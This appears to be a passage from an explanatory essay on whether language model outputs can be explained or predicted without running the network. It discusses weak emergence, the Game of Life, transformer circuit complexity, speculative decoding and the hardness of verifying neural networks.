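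Keller and Eisenmann describe a case of this sort. In a standard test of whether someone can keep track of other people's beliefs, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." The right answer is that the person expects chocolate. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, passed tests like this one. When Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist, changed the stories to remove the false belief, for example by making the bag transparent, the model often failed to adjust its answer. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors occurred because the models had not worked out that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. Stating this in the prompt corrected many of the answers. The explanation is short, and it suggests that models will also go wrong on other stories that leave a physical consequence unstated, but it does not identify the parts of the network that produce the error.

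### Three grades of explanation

These disputes suggest three grades of explanation for a network's output. A *derivation* works out the output from the weights, the input and the rules, whether or not anyone understands the result. A *mechanistic explanation* identifies which internal parts produce a behaviour and how, and researchers test it by intervening on those parts. A *usable explanation* is a correct account, compact enough for a person to reason with, of why the network behaves as it does.

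| Grade | In the exclusive-or network, for the input (1,1) | In a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1, so y = 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 | Anyone with the weights can produce it by running the model |
| Mechanistic explanation | h₂ detects that both inputs are on and cancels the count. With h₂ held at zero, the output is 2 | Researchers have to find the parts and test what they do |
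| Usable explanation | "Two inputs are on, so they cancel" | Someone has to find an account that is both short and correct |

A usable explanation often condenses a mechanistic one, but it can also come from experiments on prompts, as with the transparent bag. To illustrate how people can use an explanation, Pafla and colleagues imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain need to see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) and half a point for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if the pain has a clear cause outside the heart. Patients with at least 2 points go straight to the specialist. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points before the troponin result arrives, and the staff know that a raised level would bring the total to 2.5 and change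 the decision.

The clinic then tries a chatbot, which gives sensible-sounding reasons for its advice. When a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. The staff have no fixed rule they can check or use to predict its next answer. The chatbot's stated reasons are also output of the network, so they would need an explanation too, and on their own they do not meet any of the three grades.

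At the first grade, a network's outputs are fully explicable, but trivially so. A network with random weights produces gibberish, yet every token has a complete derivation. So does every output of a pseudorandom generator, which is designed to be hard to predict. Having a derivation therefore shows only that a computer calculated the output.

At the other two grades, the claim could turn out to be false. Researchers may propose a mechanism and find that switching off its parts does not have the effect they expected, or they may succeed with one behaviour and fail with the next. Even a mechanism that passes every test may have too many parts for a person to keep track of, so the explanation would be mechanistic but not usable. Researchers have to study networks to find out how often each of these happens, because they cannot infer it from the fact that a network is made of simple arithmetic.

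## Weak emergence: derivable from the parts, but only by simulation

Running a large language model may be the only way to derive its answer. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau gives an exact definition of weak emergence, the term for properties that can be derived only by simulating the system. He introduced the idea in 1997 to describe what scientists find when they study complicated systems with computer models, including neural networks. If such properties exist, a network's algorithms could fully explain an output that no one could predict without running the network.

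### Three kinds of emergence

People usually call something emergent when it depends on underlying processes but also seems independent of them. Bedau compares this to being both transparent and opaque. He distinguishes three kinds of emergence, each of which makes sense of this apparent contradiction differently.

A property is *nominally emergent* if a whole can have it but its parts cannot. A cup of water can be transparent, for instance, but a single molecule can't. This category is very broad. It even includes being a circle, since a circle consists of points that have no shape. Anyone who knows that the points are all the same distance from a centre can conclude at once that they form a circle. Philosophers call properties that are this easy to derive "resultant".

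A property of a system is *strongly emergent* if it depends on the system's parts but gives the system causal powers that nobody could explain from those parts, even in principle. Philosophers who take strong emergence seriously are mostly thinking of consciousness.

The parts and their interactions fully account for a *weakly emergent* property, which distinguishes it from a strongly emergent one. Unlike a resultant property, it has no simple derivation, because the interactions are too complex.

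The exact definition applies to systems that consist only of their parts, suitably arranged. Explicit rules specify how each part changes, given its own state and its neighbours' states. The low-level facts, or micro facts, are these rules, the state and position of every part, any outside input, and the outcome of any chance event. A nominally emergent property of a system S is weakly emergent if and only if it is "derivable from all of S's micro facts but only by simulation". For a language model, the micro facts would include the weights, the prompt and any random numbers the software uses to pick tokens.

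A simulation works out the state of every part at every step, as the system itself does. A shortcut reaches the result with much less work. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) illustrates the difference with a population that starts from one bacterium, in which every bacterium divides in two each generation and none die. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 1,023 additions to get through ten generations. A program that doubles the total each time needs ten steps. The formula 2ⁿ can be calculated in four multiplications (2 × 2 = 4, 4 × 4 = 16, 16 × 16 = 256, 256 × 4 = 1,024), without working out how many bacteria there were in the third generation or the ninth. Because this shortcut exists, the size of the population isn't weakly emergent.

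### Five cells and 1,103 steps

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the late 1960s. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. All the cells change at once, according to two rules:

- A living cell stays alive if it has two or three living neighbours. Otherwise it dies.
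- A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours.

Some patterns are easy to predict. In a two-by-two block, every living cell has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block never changes. Three living cells in a row, called a "blinker", switch between horizontal and vertical forever. The glider, a particular group of five living cells, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal.

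The R pentomino also has five cells. Its first step looks like this, with X for a living cell:

```
. X X          X X X
X X .    →     X . .
. X .          X X .
```

The middle cell has four living neighbours, so it dies. The dead cells at the top left and bottom left have three each, so they come alive. The other four living cells have two or three and survive, which makes six in all. *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life* (Alcover, 2016) lists the totals from the starting five onward. The first twelve are 5, 6, 7, 9, 8, 9, 12, 11, 18, 11, 11 and 10, which show no obvious pattern.

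The R pentomino might keep growing forever, for instance by sending out one glider after another. According to Bedau, the only way to find out is to run the game. The growth stops after 1,103 steps. LifeWiki's *R-pentomino* gives the final population as 116 cells, which form blocks, blinkers, a few other stable shapes and six gliders that keep travelling outwards. Similar shapes are a poor guide to this result, because every other shape of fewer than six joined cells settles within ten steps.

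Some systems with simple rules can be predicted without simulation. In a game that Bedau calls All Life, every cell is alive at the next step, whatever came before. In Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if any of its neighbours is alive, and living cells never die. We can work out without a computer that the R pentomino would fill the grid immediately in All Life, and that it would grow by one cell in every direction at each step of Spreading Life. The Game of Life also consists of cells that follow a local rule, but it seems to lack such a shortcut.

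### Why a perfect calculator would have to take every step

Bedau imagines a calculator that never makes a mistake and is many orders of magnitude faster than any human. He names it after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present state of every particle. The calculator might compute the fate of the R pentomino in an instant, but it would still have to work through all 1,103 steps in order, because greater speed reduces the time each step takes without removing any steps.

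The definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has discovered them. If someone later found a formula for how patterns grow in the Game of Life, the fact that the R pentomino eventually stops growing would turn out never to have been weakly emergent.

The perfect calculator could still compute the result before the game reached it, because it runs faster than the game. Similarly, a company can run a copy of its model and read the answer before a user sees it. Both are compatible with weak emergence, which rules out deriving the result with much less computation than the system itself uses.

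The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process without shortcuts *computationally irreducible*, and Bedau equates this property with weak emergence. The common explanation, that no formula gives step n directly, is vague until someone specifies which operations a formula may contain, as Zwirn (2023) points out in *Explaining Emergence*. Zwirn defines the term formally, with f(n) as the state of the system at step n. The function f is computationally irreducible if every program that computes f(n) has to pass through results close to f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1). "Close" means that a short calculation would turn the program's intermediate result into the true one, taking no more than about one nth of the time that the fastest step-by-step program needs for the whole job. It follows that no program can compute f faster than the fastest one that goes through every step.

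This definition covers all values of n, and it is hard to see how a definition could work for a single case. Anyone who has watched the R pentomino can remember that it stops at step 1,103, and remembering takes almost no computation. Although remembering isn't a derivation, a program that contained the answer would be just as quick. A definition can exclude such programs only by covering a whole range of inputs or steps.

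Irreducibility is also hard to prove. Zwirn admits that nobody has shown that Langton's ant, a standard example, meets the formal definition. The ant walks on a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a black square and left on a white one, and changes the square's colour as it leaves. After about 10,000 apparently random steps, it begins to repeat a 104-step pattern that carries it away in a straight line. Zwirn reports that people know this only from observation, because nobody has proved that it must happen.

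Mathematicians have proved that no single method, and therefore no general shortcut, can determine for every starting pattern in the Game of Life whether it will eventually die out. But the claim that the R pentomino in particular has no shortcut is based on nobody having found one.

### The compatibility argument

Weak emergence supports an argument that an output can be both fully derivable and unpredictable:

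1. The low-level facts about a network fix its outputs.
2. If those facts fix an output, then someone could in principle derive it from them, at worst by simulation.
3. The existence of a derivation doesn't imply the existence of a shortcut.
4. Predicting an output without running the network requires a shortcut.
5. So an output can be fully derivable and still be unpredictable without running the network.

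For neural networks, premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, because a forward pass derives the output from the low-level facts. The Game of Life makes premise 3 plausible, since every state follows from the one before, but there is no general method for predicting every pattern's fate. Most objections concern premise 4, which depends on what counts as a prediction. The conclusion is only that an output *can* have both properties. Whether the outputs of real networks have both depends on whether those networks have shortcuts.

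The argument is about derivations, which need not help anyone understand the property derived. A weakly emergent property can also have a better explanation. Bedau compares two patterns that each send out six evenly spaced gliders. One is an irregular arrangement of cells that happens to do this once, and the only explanation is the history of every cell involved. The other is a glider gun, a structure that sends out a glider every 46 steps. Knowing that it is a gun explains the six gliders and implies that more would have followed if something had destroyed those six. Many different arrangements of cells are glider guns, and the same explanation works for all of them.

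Bedau counts being a glider gun as a weakly emergent property. But someone who has watched an undisturbed gun go through one full cycle can work out that it will send out a thousand gliders in the next 46,000 steps, without simulating those steps. A good high-level explanation can therefore provide a shortcut to predicting at least part of what the system does.

### Strong emergence would defeat the argument

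If strong emergence occurred in neural networks, premise 1 would be false. A network as a whole would have causal powers beyond those of its parts, and someone who knew every weight and rule could still derive the wrong output.

Bedau accepts that strong emergence is possible and that people should believe in it if the evidence is strong enough, but he finds no sign of it in current science. He writes that almost all attempts to provide scientific evidence return to one example, the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's explanation of consciousness from the 1960s. He also doubts that strong emergence could ever be of much use to science, because the new powers would have no further explanation. Two decades later, Zwirn writes that nobody now defends the strong emergence of the British philosophers of the late 19th and early 20th centuries, who thought that new forces appear when matter is arranged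 in certain ways. Some philosophers, such as David Chalmers, still argue that consciousness is strongly emergent.

Engineers could test a neural network for strong emergence directly. If a strongly emergent power influenced the output, a chip's results would differ from the arithmetic, and recalculating them on another machine would reveal the difference. When Thinking Machines Lab kept the order of the additions fixed, the same prompt gave the same answer all 1,000 times, so there was no variation for an extra power to explain.

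Wholes influence their parts in an ordinary sense, but this doesn't contradict premise 1. For example, a glider gun makes a cell in its path come alive for four steps out of every 46. Bedau argues that this effect consists entirely of cells affecting their neighbours, one step at a time.

### Predicting roughly

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that computational irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. The term has several possible meanings, and each of them rules out only a very demanding kind of prediction:

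- It may refer to the halting problem, Turing's result that no single method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Different methods could still give the right answer in a great many cases.
- It may mean that no other method's running time grows more slowly as the problem gets larger. This guarantees an advantage only for large enough problems. In the bacteria example, a clumsy version of the doubling program is slower for the first few generations than the program that adds bacteria one at a time.
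- It may mean that the problem is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. This applies to exact solutions, and people often find good approximate ones quickly.

Coarse-graining, such as replacing groups of cells with single, less detailed ones, can make even a seemingly irreducible automaton easy to predict.

Scientists generally treat prediction as a matter of degree. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, which is based on the difference between the probability they gave to each outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't). The differences are squared, added up for each day and averaged over the days. With two possible outcomes, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Suppose it rains ten days in a row and two forecasters both predict rain on six of the days. If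 one is always 60% confident and the other always 90% confident, the first scores 0.48 and the second 0.66. Someone who, without running the model, gave a 92% probability to Qwen3 answering 42 when asked for a random number would have scored about 0.15 on the 24 recorded answers.

Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks this leaves Bedau with a dilemma. If predictions must be perfectly accurate, no physical system is predictable and everything in nature counts as emergent. If good approximations are enough, irreducibility can't guarantee that anything is unpredictable.

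The first half of this dilemma is less serious for computers than for the weather. Nobody can measure or forecast a temperature with perfect precision, but a cell in the Game of Life is either alive or dead, and a predicted token is either right or wrong. People can predict All Life exactly without simulating it, but as far as anyone knows, they can't do the same for the Game of Life in general. So exact prediction without simulation is a standard that some systems meet and others apparently don't.

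The second half of the dilemma holds. A person may be confident that a model will get a sum right without knowing how it will phrase the answer. The compatibility argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that an output can be fully derivable while its exact content is unpredictable, though other facts about it may be easy to predict.

### Laws learned by watching

Another objection is that people can learn how a system behaves by observing it, without deriving anything. Bedau himself provides examples by changing the rules of the Game of Life. In 3-3 Life, a living cell survives only if it has exactly three living neighbours, and every pattern quickly shrinks to a few small shapes that stay still or blink. In 2-2 Life, cells need exactly two living neighbours to come alive or to survive, and almost every starting pattern spreads across the grid in a constantly changing mess. After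 a few experiments, anyone can predict that the next pattern in 3-3 Life won't grow forever.

Bedau considers the absence of endless growth in 3-3 Life weakly emergent, even though people know this general law from experience, just as they know that a rock can break a window. His definition concerns only what follows with certainty from the low-level facts. People still have to run the game to find out exactly which small shapes will remain.

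This reply is consistent, but it means a property can be weakly emergent and still easy to predict. Premise 4 is true only if "shortcut" includes quick estimates based on experience. In that case, the lack of a quick *derivation* isn't enough to make an output unpredictable. Neural networks seem to behave similarly. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, a network's final accuracy was much easier to forecast than its individual mistakes.

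Laws learned from observation can also fail without warning. Someone who had seen every other shape of fewer than six joined cells settle within ten steps would have had good reason to expect the R pentomino to do the same, but it takes far longer.

### Emergence relative to a theory or an observer

Hempel and Oppenheim thought that a phenomenon is emergent only relative to the theories of the time. As Tabatabaei Ghomi describes their view, a phenomenon stops being emergent once science finds the theories and facts that explain it. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that many phenomena in biology and economics still seem emergent despite great advances in the more basic sciences, so ignorance may not be the only reason they seem that way.

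Under Bedau's definition, whether a system is weakly emergent is an objective fact that doesn't depend on current theory, because an undiscovered shortcut counts as much as a known one. But people can judge only by the shortcuts they know of, so any claim that a particular system is weakly emergent is provisional.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, relate emergence to the observer's computing power. They imagine an observer who wants to describe some data X as briefly as possible, using a program P that runs within a time limit T. The description has two parts, the program and whatever information is still needed to pin down the data. The best program is the one that minimises

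|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data, and E stands for the average. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, a measure of how much structure the observer can make use of. The other term measures how random the data still look. To an observer with limited time and no seed, the output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no structure and looks almost completely random, although a short program produced it.

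Finzi and colleagues define emergence by comparing two observers, one with much less computing time than the other. To predict one step of an emergent process, both need programs of about the same length. To predict many steps, the weaker observer needs a longer program than the stronger one, and the difference in length grows without limit as the system gets larger. In the Game of Life, the stronger observer can apply the short rule repeatedly. The weaker one doesn't have time to do this, and predicts better by learning about gliders, blocks and guns and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their definition, but they found similar behaviour in experiments with simpler automata.

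In one experiment, researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned Rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, and made no progress on Rule 30, which looks random. On Rule 54, which produces gliders and other structures, they kept improving slowly. In another experiment on Rule 54, some models had to give the final state directly, while others could write out the states in between. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Beyond a certain point, the models that wrote out the steps suddenly did better and had much lower epiplexity, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

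Emergence in this sense is relative to an observer but still objective, because the best program for a given time limit has a definite length. Bedau's perfect calculator has no time limit, so a system can be emergent under one definition and not the other. The experiments also support Tabatabaei Ghomi's point about rough predictions, because the direct models could not simulate every step but still learned enough about the patterns to do better than guessing.

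Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that Bedau's definition is too broad, because a random scatter of living cells may also be derivable only by simulation. She adds the condition that a weakly emergent state must have a description shorter than a list of every cell. The gibberish of a neural network with random weights may also be derivable only by simulation, so the need for simulation can't distinguish an ability such as translation from noise.

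### Kim and Havlík on neural networks

Daria Kim and Vladimír Havlík both describe neural networks as emergent, but they seem to disagree about whether the parts explain the whole. In the Max Planck Law article, Kim says that a network consists of numbers that interact according to fixed mathematical rules. Its emergent capacity is to make predictions from new data, which a single unit can't do, just as a single brick can't provide shelter. But the numbers and rules fully determine this capacity, and the model can't act against the causes that produced it. Kim concludes that the capacity is weakly emergent and that the network's low-level parts can fully explain it.

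These are good reasons to accept premise 1 and reject strong emergence, but they don't establish weak emergence in Bedau's sense. The comparison with a brick shows only that the capacity is nominally emergent, and Kim's description would fit a network just as well if its every output could be derived without simulation. Kim uses "weak" more broadly, for anything that arises from the parts without new causes. "Exhaustively explained" is also a stronger claim than "exhaustively determined". The outputs can be derived from the numbers and rules, but as Kim acknowledges, people have only limited insight into what the numbers mean.

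Havlík calls the micro and macro levels "symmetrically irreducible", meaning that we cannot analytically infer a model's abilities from the behaviour of all its units, or the units' behaviour from the model's abilities.

If an "analytical way" to infer a network's abilities from its units is something like a formula, its absence doesn't rule out a shortcut. The program that doubles the number of bacteria uses no formula for the nth generation, yet it needs ten steps instead of 1,023. If there is no shortcut either, simulation still gives the result. Havlík suggests, though only hypothetically, that Bedau's account of cellular automata might apply to networks. If it does, the abilities follow from the low-level facts, as Kim says. A description of each unit in isolation would not be enough to derive them, but a derivation also includes the weights, which specify how the units are connected.

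We can't always infer how a system's units are set up from what the system can do, even when no one would call the system irreducible. For example, many different sets of weights let a network compute exclusive-or, so someone who knows only that it does this can't tell what its weights are. But given any one of these sets, they can work out what the network does in about a minute. Similarly, many low-level arrangements produce the same high-level behaviour in Bedau's glider guns, and the behaviour can still follow from each arrangement.

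Havlík has better support from physics for a stronger claim, that knowing everything about the parts may not be enough to derive the behaviour of the whole. He cites philosophers and physicists who doubt that the laws of thermodynamics follow from the behaviour of molecules alone, because the derivations rely on some quantities measured in experiments on the whole system. In a neural network, by contrast, the weights, the input and the rules are enough to produce every output, as anyone can confirm by running the network.

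Havlík also considers mechanistic explanation an unsatisfactory goal, because he sees no way, even in principle, to deduce how a network generalises from a detailed description of its units. This can't be true of all networks, since we can deduce everything the exclusive-or network does from its nine weights and biases. It may be true in practice of large language models, but researchers can test that by looking for mechanisms.

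So Havlík's argument supports at most the claim that there is no shortcut to simulation, and he assumes this without proving it. He and Kim agree that a trained network is deterministic, but disagree about whether the algorithms that determine an ability also explain it.

Havlík also applies his argument to training, suggesting that the only way to derive a network's future abilities is to let them develop as training adjusts the weights. Here the low-level facts are the training algorithm, the data and the starting weights, and simulating the process means carrying out the training run. His claim could be true even if the finished network were easy to predict. It could also turn out to be false if someone found a way to forecast abilities with less computation than training takes. In either case, the finished network's abilities would still follow from its weights.

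## Whether an output can be known without running the network

Whether someone can know a language model's output without running the model depends on what they want to know. Working out the next token takes one forward pass. A long answer takes thousands of passes, each needing the previous token. A guarantee about every possible prompt would take more passes than anyone could run.

### One pass is wide but shallow

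A forward pass takes a lot of arithmetic, but few of its steps have to be done in sequence. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights but only 126 layers, and chips can do most of the multiplications within a layer at the same time. The number of layers doesn't depend on the prompt's length.

Computer scientists describe this kind of computation with logic circuits, which are diagrams of simple gates that turn bits into other bits. These are different from the circuits that researchers look for inside trained networks. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. A threshold gate checks whether the number of 1s among its inputs is at least, or at most, some threshold k. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number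 of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's length.

A circuit of fixed depth can do some calculations that seem to need many steps in sequence. Suppose someone wants to know whether an odd number of 100 switches are on. The obvious method is to go along the row and change the answer at every switch that is on, which takes about 100 sequential steps. A threshold circuit can instead test every odd number from 1 to 99 at once. For each number, one gate checks whether at least that many switches are on, another checks whether at most that many are on, and a third checks whether both are true. A final gate checks whether any of the 50 tests succeeded. The circuit has a depth of three, so it needs only three sequential steps, but its 151 gates do no less work in total than the obvious method.

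In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. This is generous, since real models use a fixed precision, such as 16 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

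Some easily stated problems probably lie outside TC⁰. One is to find the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction is easy to follow, but each arrangement depends on the one before, and most experts believe that no threshold circuit of fixed depth can give the final order for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can do it in one pass, whatever its weights. The limit applies only to sufficiently long lists, so a large network may still handle ten or fifty instructions correctly.

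Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem weakens the idea that a single pass through the network is irreducible. A lack of shortcuts matters most when a process has a great many sequential steps, and a pass has only as many as the network has layers. A shortcut to a single token would have to reduce the arithmetic rather than the number of steps, perhaps by leaving out weights that hardly affect that token. The theorem limits the depth of the computation but doesn't show how much of it could be left out.

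### Long answers can be as serial as any computation

Merrill and Sabharwal's first theorem doesn't cover a model that reads back its own earlier tokens, as it does when it writes a long answer. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens before its answer to a prompt of n tokens:

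| Intermediate tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and possibly more |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

The tokens help with the five cups because each pass then has to make only one small update. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so the model can write down the current one after each instruction, and the next pass reads it, applies one more instruction and writes the result. To imitate a general computer, the transformer records one step of the computer's work in each token. Its attention mechanism, which lets one position in the text use information from others, looks up what the computer last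 wrote at the relevant place in its memory. With t intermediate tokens, a transformer can carry out t steps of such a computer.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using circuit theory. A transformer with T intermediate steps can compute anything a logic circuit of size T can, even if the circuit is very deep. Both results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also need slightly non-standard versions of attention and of the operation that rescales numbers between layers.

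If some problems in P have no shallow circuits, these results rule out one kind of general shortcut, a shallow parallel method that gives the last token of a long answer for any transformer and any prompt. A transformer can imitate any polynomial-time algorithm, so such a method would also solve every problem in P with a shallow circuit.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call a problem *inherently serial* if it can't be solved by any circuit of polynomial size whose depth grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the input's length. They argue that many practical problems are inherently serial, including mathematical questions and predicting the movements of many interacting bodies. Their simplest example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight short rules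 specify it completely, yet it can carry out any computation.

Liu and colleagues' definition of "inherently serial" rules out dramatic shortcuts but not modest ones, so it doesn't support their claim that computing a cell's state in Rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence. A cell's state after five steps depends on 11 of the original cells, which have 2,048 possible combinations of states. Someone could make a table of all 2,048 results and use it to jump five steps at a time, reaching step 1,000 after 200 rounds of lookups. Longer jumps soon become impractical, because a 20-step jump needs a table with about two trillion entries.

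The claim is also about the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method might solve most of the instances that come up in practice, or give approximate answers that are good enough. A system can also produce its output in many steps without being serial in their sense. Diffusion models generate images by refining random noise over many rounds, and Liu and colleagues proved that if each round is a TC⁰ computation, the model stays within TC⁰ even with an unlimited number of rounds.

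If the conjecture about P is true, there is therefore no general shortcut this dramatic for a language model that imitates a computer step by step. Most answers that language models write are more predictable than that, and engineers already exploit this.

### A small model that guesses a large one's words

In *speculative decoding*, a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens of a large one. The large model cannot generate several tokens in parallel, but once it has the guesses, it can check them all in a single pass by computing its own probabilities at every position. That pass covers all K drafted tokens and the position after them (*Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, 2026).

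The simplest version uses greedy decoding. The software accepts a guess if it is the token to which the large model gives the highest probability, and throws away everything after the first wrong guess. When the software picks tokens at random, it needs a subtler rule. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the chance of accepting a drafted token as

min(1, p/d)

where p is the probability that the large model gives to the token and d is the small model's. The software always accepts a token that the large model considers at least as likely as the small one does. It sometimes rejects a token that the small model favours too much. Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow we expect" and there are only three possible next words:

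| Word | Large model, p | Small model, d | Chance of acceptance | Proposed and accepted, d × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| snow | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| hail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The software accepts the guess 80% of the time. After a rejection, it draws from the words that the small model proposed too rarely, in proportion to the shortfall p − d. Here only "rain" has a shortfall, so it gets the remaining 20% and ends up with 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. All three words now have exactly the large model's probabilities. A worse small model slows the process but doesn't change how likely any answer is.

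The acceptance rate also measures how well the small model predicts the large one. According to *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026), it equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. In the example, the distance is half of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0, or 0.2.

Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google, among the inventors of the method, published acceptance rates in 2023. Their large model, T5-XXL, had 11 billion weights, and the smallest draft model had 77 million, less than 1% as many. When the models translated from English to German, the rate was 75% with greedy decoding and 62% with random draws at a temperature of 1. For summaries of news articles, the rates were 65% and 53%. A table listing the token that most often follows each token, used in place of a neural network as the draft model, had a rate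 of about 20% on the translations.

*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) reports that the guesses don't get worse as an answer gets longer, at least with draft models not trained specially for the task. Over chains of reasoning 16,000 tokens long, acceptance if anything rose slightly.

These rates don't mean that a small model could write most of a large model's answer by itself. Each guess starts from the text the large model has accepted so far, so the small model is corrected after every mistake. Without corrections, if each guess still had a 75% chance of being right, the small model would match 100 tokens in a row about once in three trillion attempts. Its version might still mean much the same thing, just as "New York City" and "Queens, New York" both continued the sentence about Feynman's birthplace.

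Speculative decoding also runs the large model over every token in the final answer. It saves time because the chips spend much of each pass fetching weights from memory, and they can check several tokens after fetching the weights once. The total arithmetic usually goes up, since the software throws away some of the work. The software can guess tokens without running the large model, but it has to run the large model to confirm them.

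The guesses are nevertheless real predictions, and they take very little compute. A claim that a language model's output is irreducible should therefore specify how much of the output it covers and how accurate a prediction has to be. The next token is often predictable with less than a hundredth of the compute, while the exact wording of a long answer usually isn't. An average acceptance rate may also be unrepresentative of the cases that people care about most. Much of a mathematical proof is routine wording that a small model can supply, but its few wrong guesses may come at the steps that contain the idea.

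### Checking every possible input

Finding out whether a model will *ever* give a certain output is a different problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, and each run of the network tests only one. Even a person with plenty of computing power needs a method that doesn't require running every prompt.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network over all inputs is NP-hard. They showed that a method for doing this could also solve 3-SAT, a famous logic problem. It asks whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A simplified version of their construction uses one unit for each condition. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit for this condition computes

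max(0, c − a − b)

This equals 1 when a and b are false and c is true, the only case that breaks the condition, and 0 in the other seven cases. If the output adds up all such units, it counts the broken conditions. Asking whether any input makes the output zero is then the same as asking whether the conditions have a solution. (The full proof has extra units for inputs between 0 and 1.)

A pass through this network is easy to compute and each unit has an obvious purpose, so we understand it far better than any language model. But with enough conditions, we may be unable to tell whether its output ever reaches zero. Even a complete mechanistic explanation doesn't guarantee an answer to every question about what a network will do.

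Proving that no solution exists can also be much harder than finding one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and anyone could check its length by adding up the distances. Other researchers took until May 2004 to prove that no shorter route exists, using the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one processor. Similarly, a million harmless answers don't prove that a model will never give a dangerous one, though a single prompt is enough to prove that it can.

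NP-hardness, like inherent seriality, concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues also built a program that proved properties of particular aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Estimating a network's average behavior also often takes less computation than ruling out every exception.

### Which hardness assumptions still hold

Most of these limits depend on conjectures, and some related conjectures turned out to be false in October 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some positive constant ε. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recount, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Their running time is

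2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough. The same algorithms work for conditions with any fixed number of variables, so they also refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim about such problems.

These refutations remove the support for two limits on shortcuts. The first is on checking a network. Katz's construction needs only a few units per variable and one per condition, so the old hypothesis implied that checking a network with k units takes time exponential in k. The second is on computing a single pass. In 2022, Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues showed that computing attention takes time roughly proportional to the square of the prompt's length, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. It is false, so there may be a faster method, though the refutation doesn't supply one.

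Brunner and colleagues propose relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. The hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any positive ε. They proved that many of the old bounds still hold with slightly smaller exponents. If the hypothesis is true, applying their method to Katz's construction shows that no algorithm can check every network with k units in time 2^(k^(1−ε)).

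| Assumption | What depends on it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some problems in P have no shallow circuits | Inherently serial problems exist, and long answers have no general parallel shortcut | Widely believed, unproved |
| Rearranging five cups is outside TC⁰ | No transformer can do it in one pass for lists of every length | Widely believed, unproved |
| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time method checks every ReLU network | Widely believed, unproved |
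| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Checking takes exponential time | False |
| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | Exact attention takes roughly quadratic time | False |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Checking takes nearly exponential time | Plausible, unproved |

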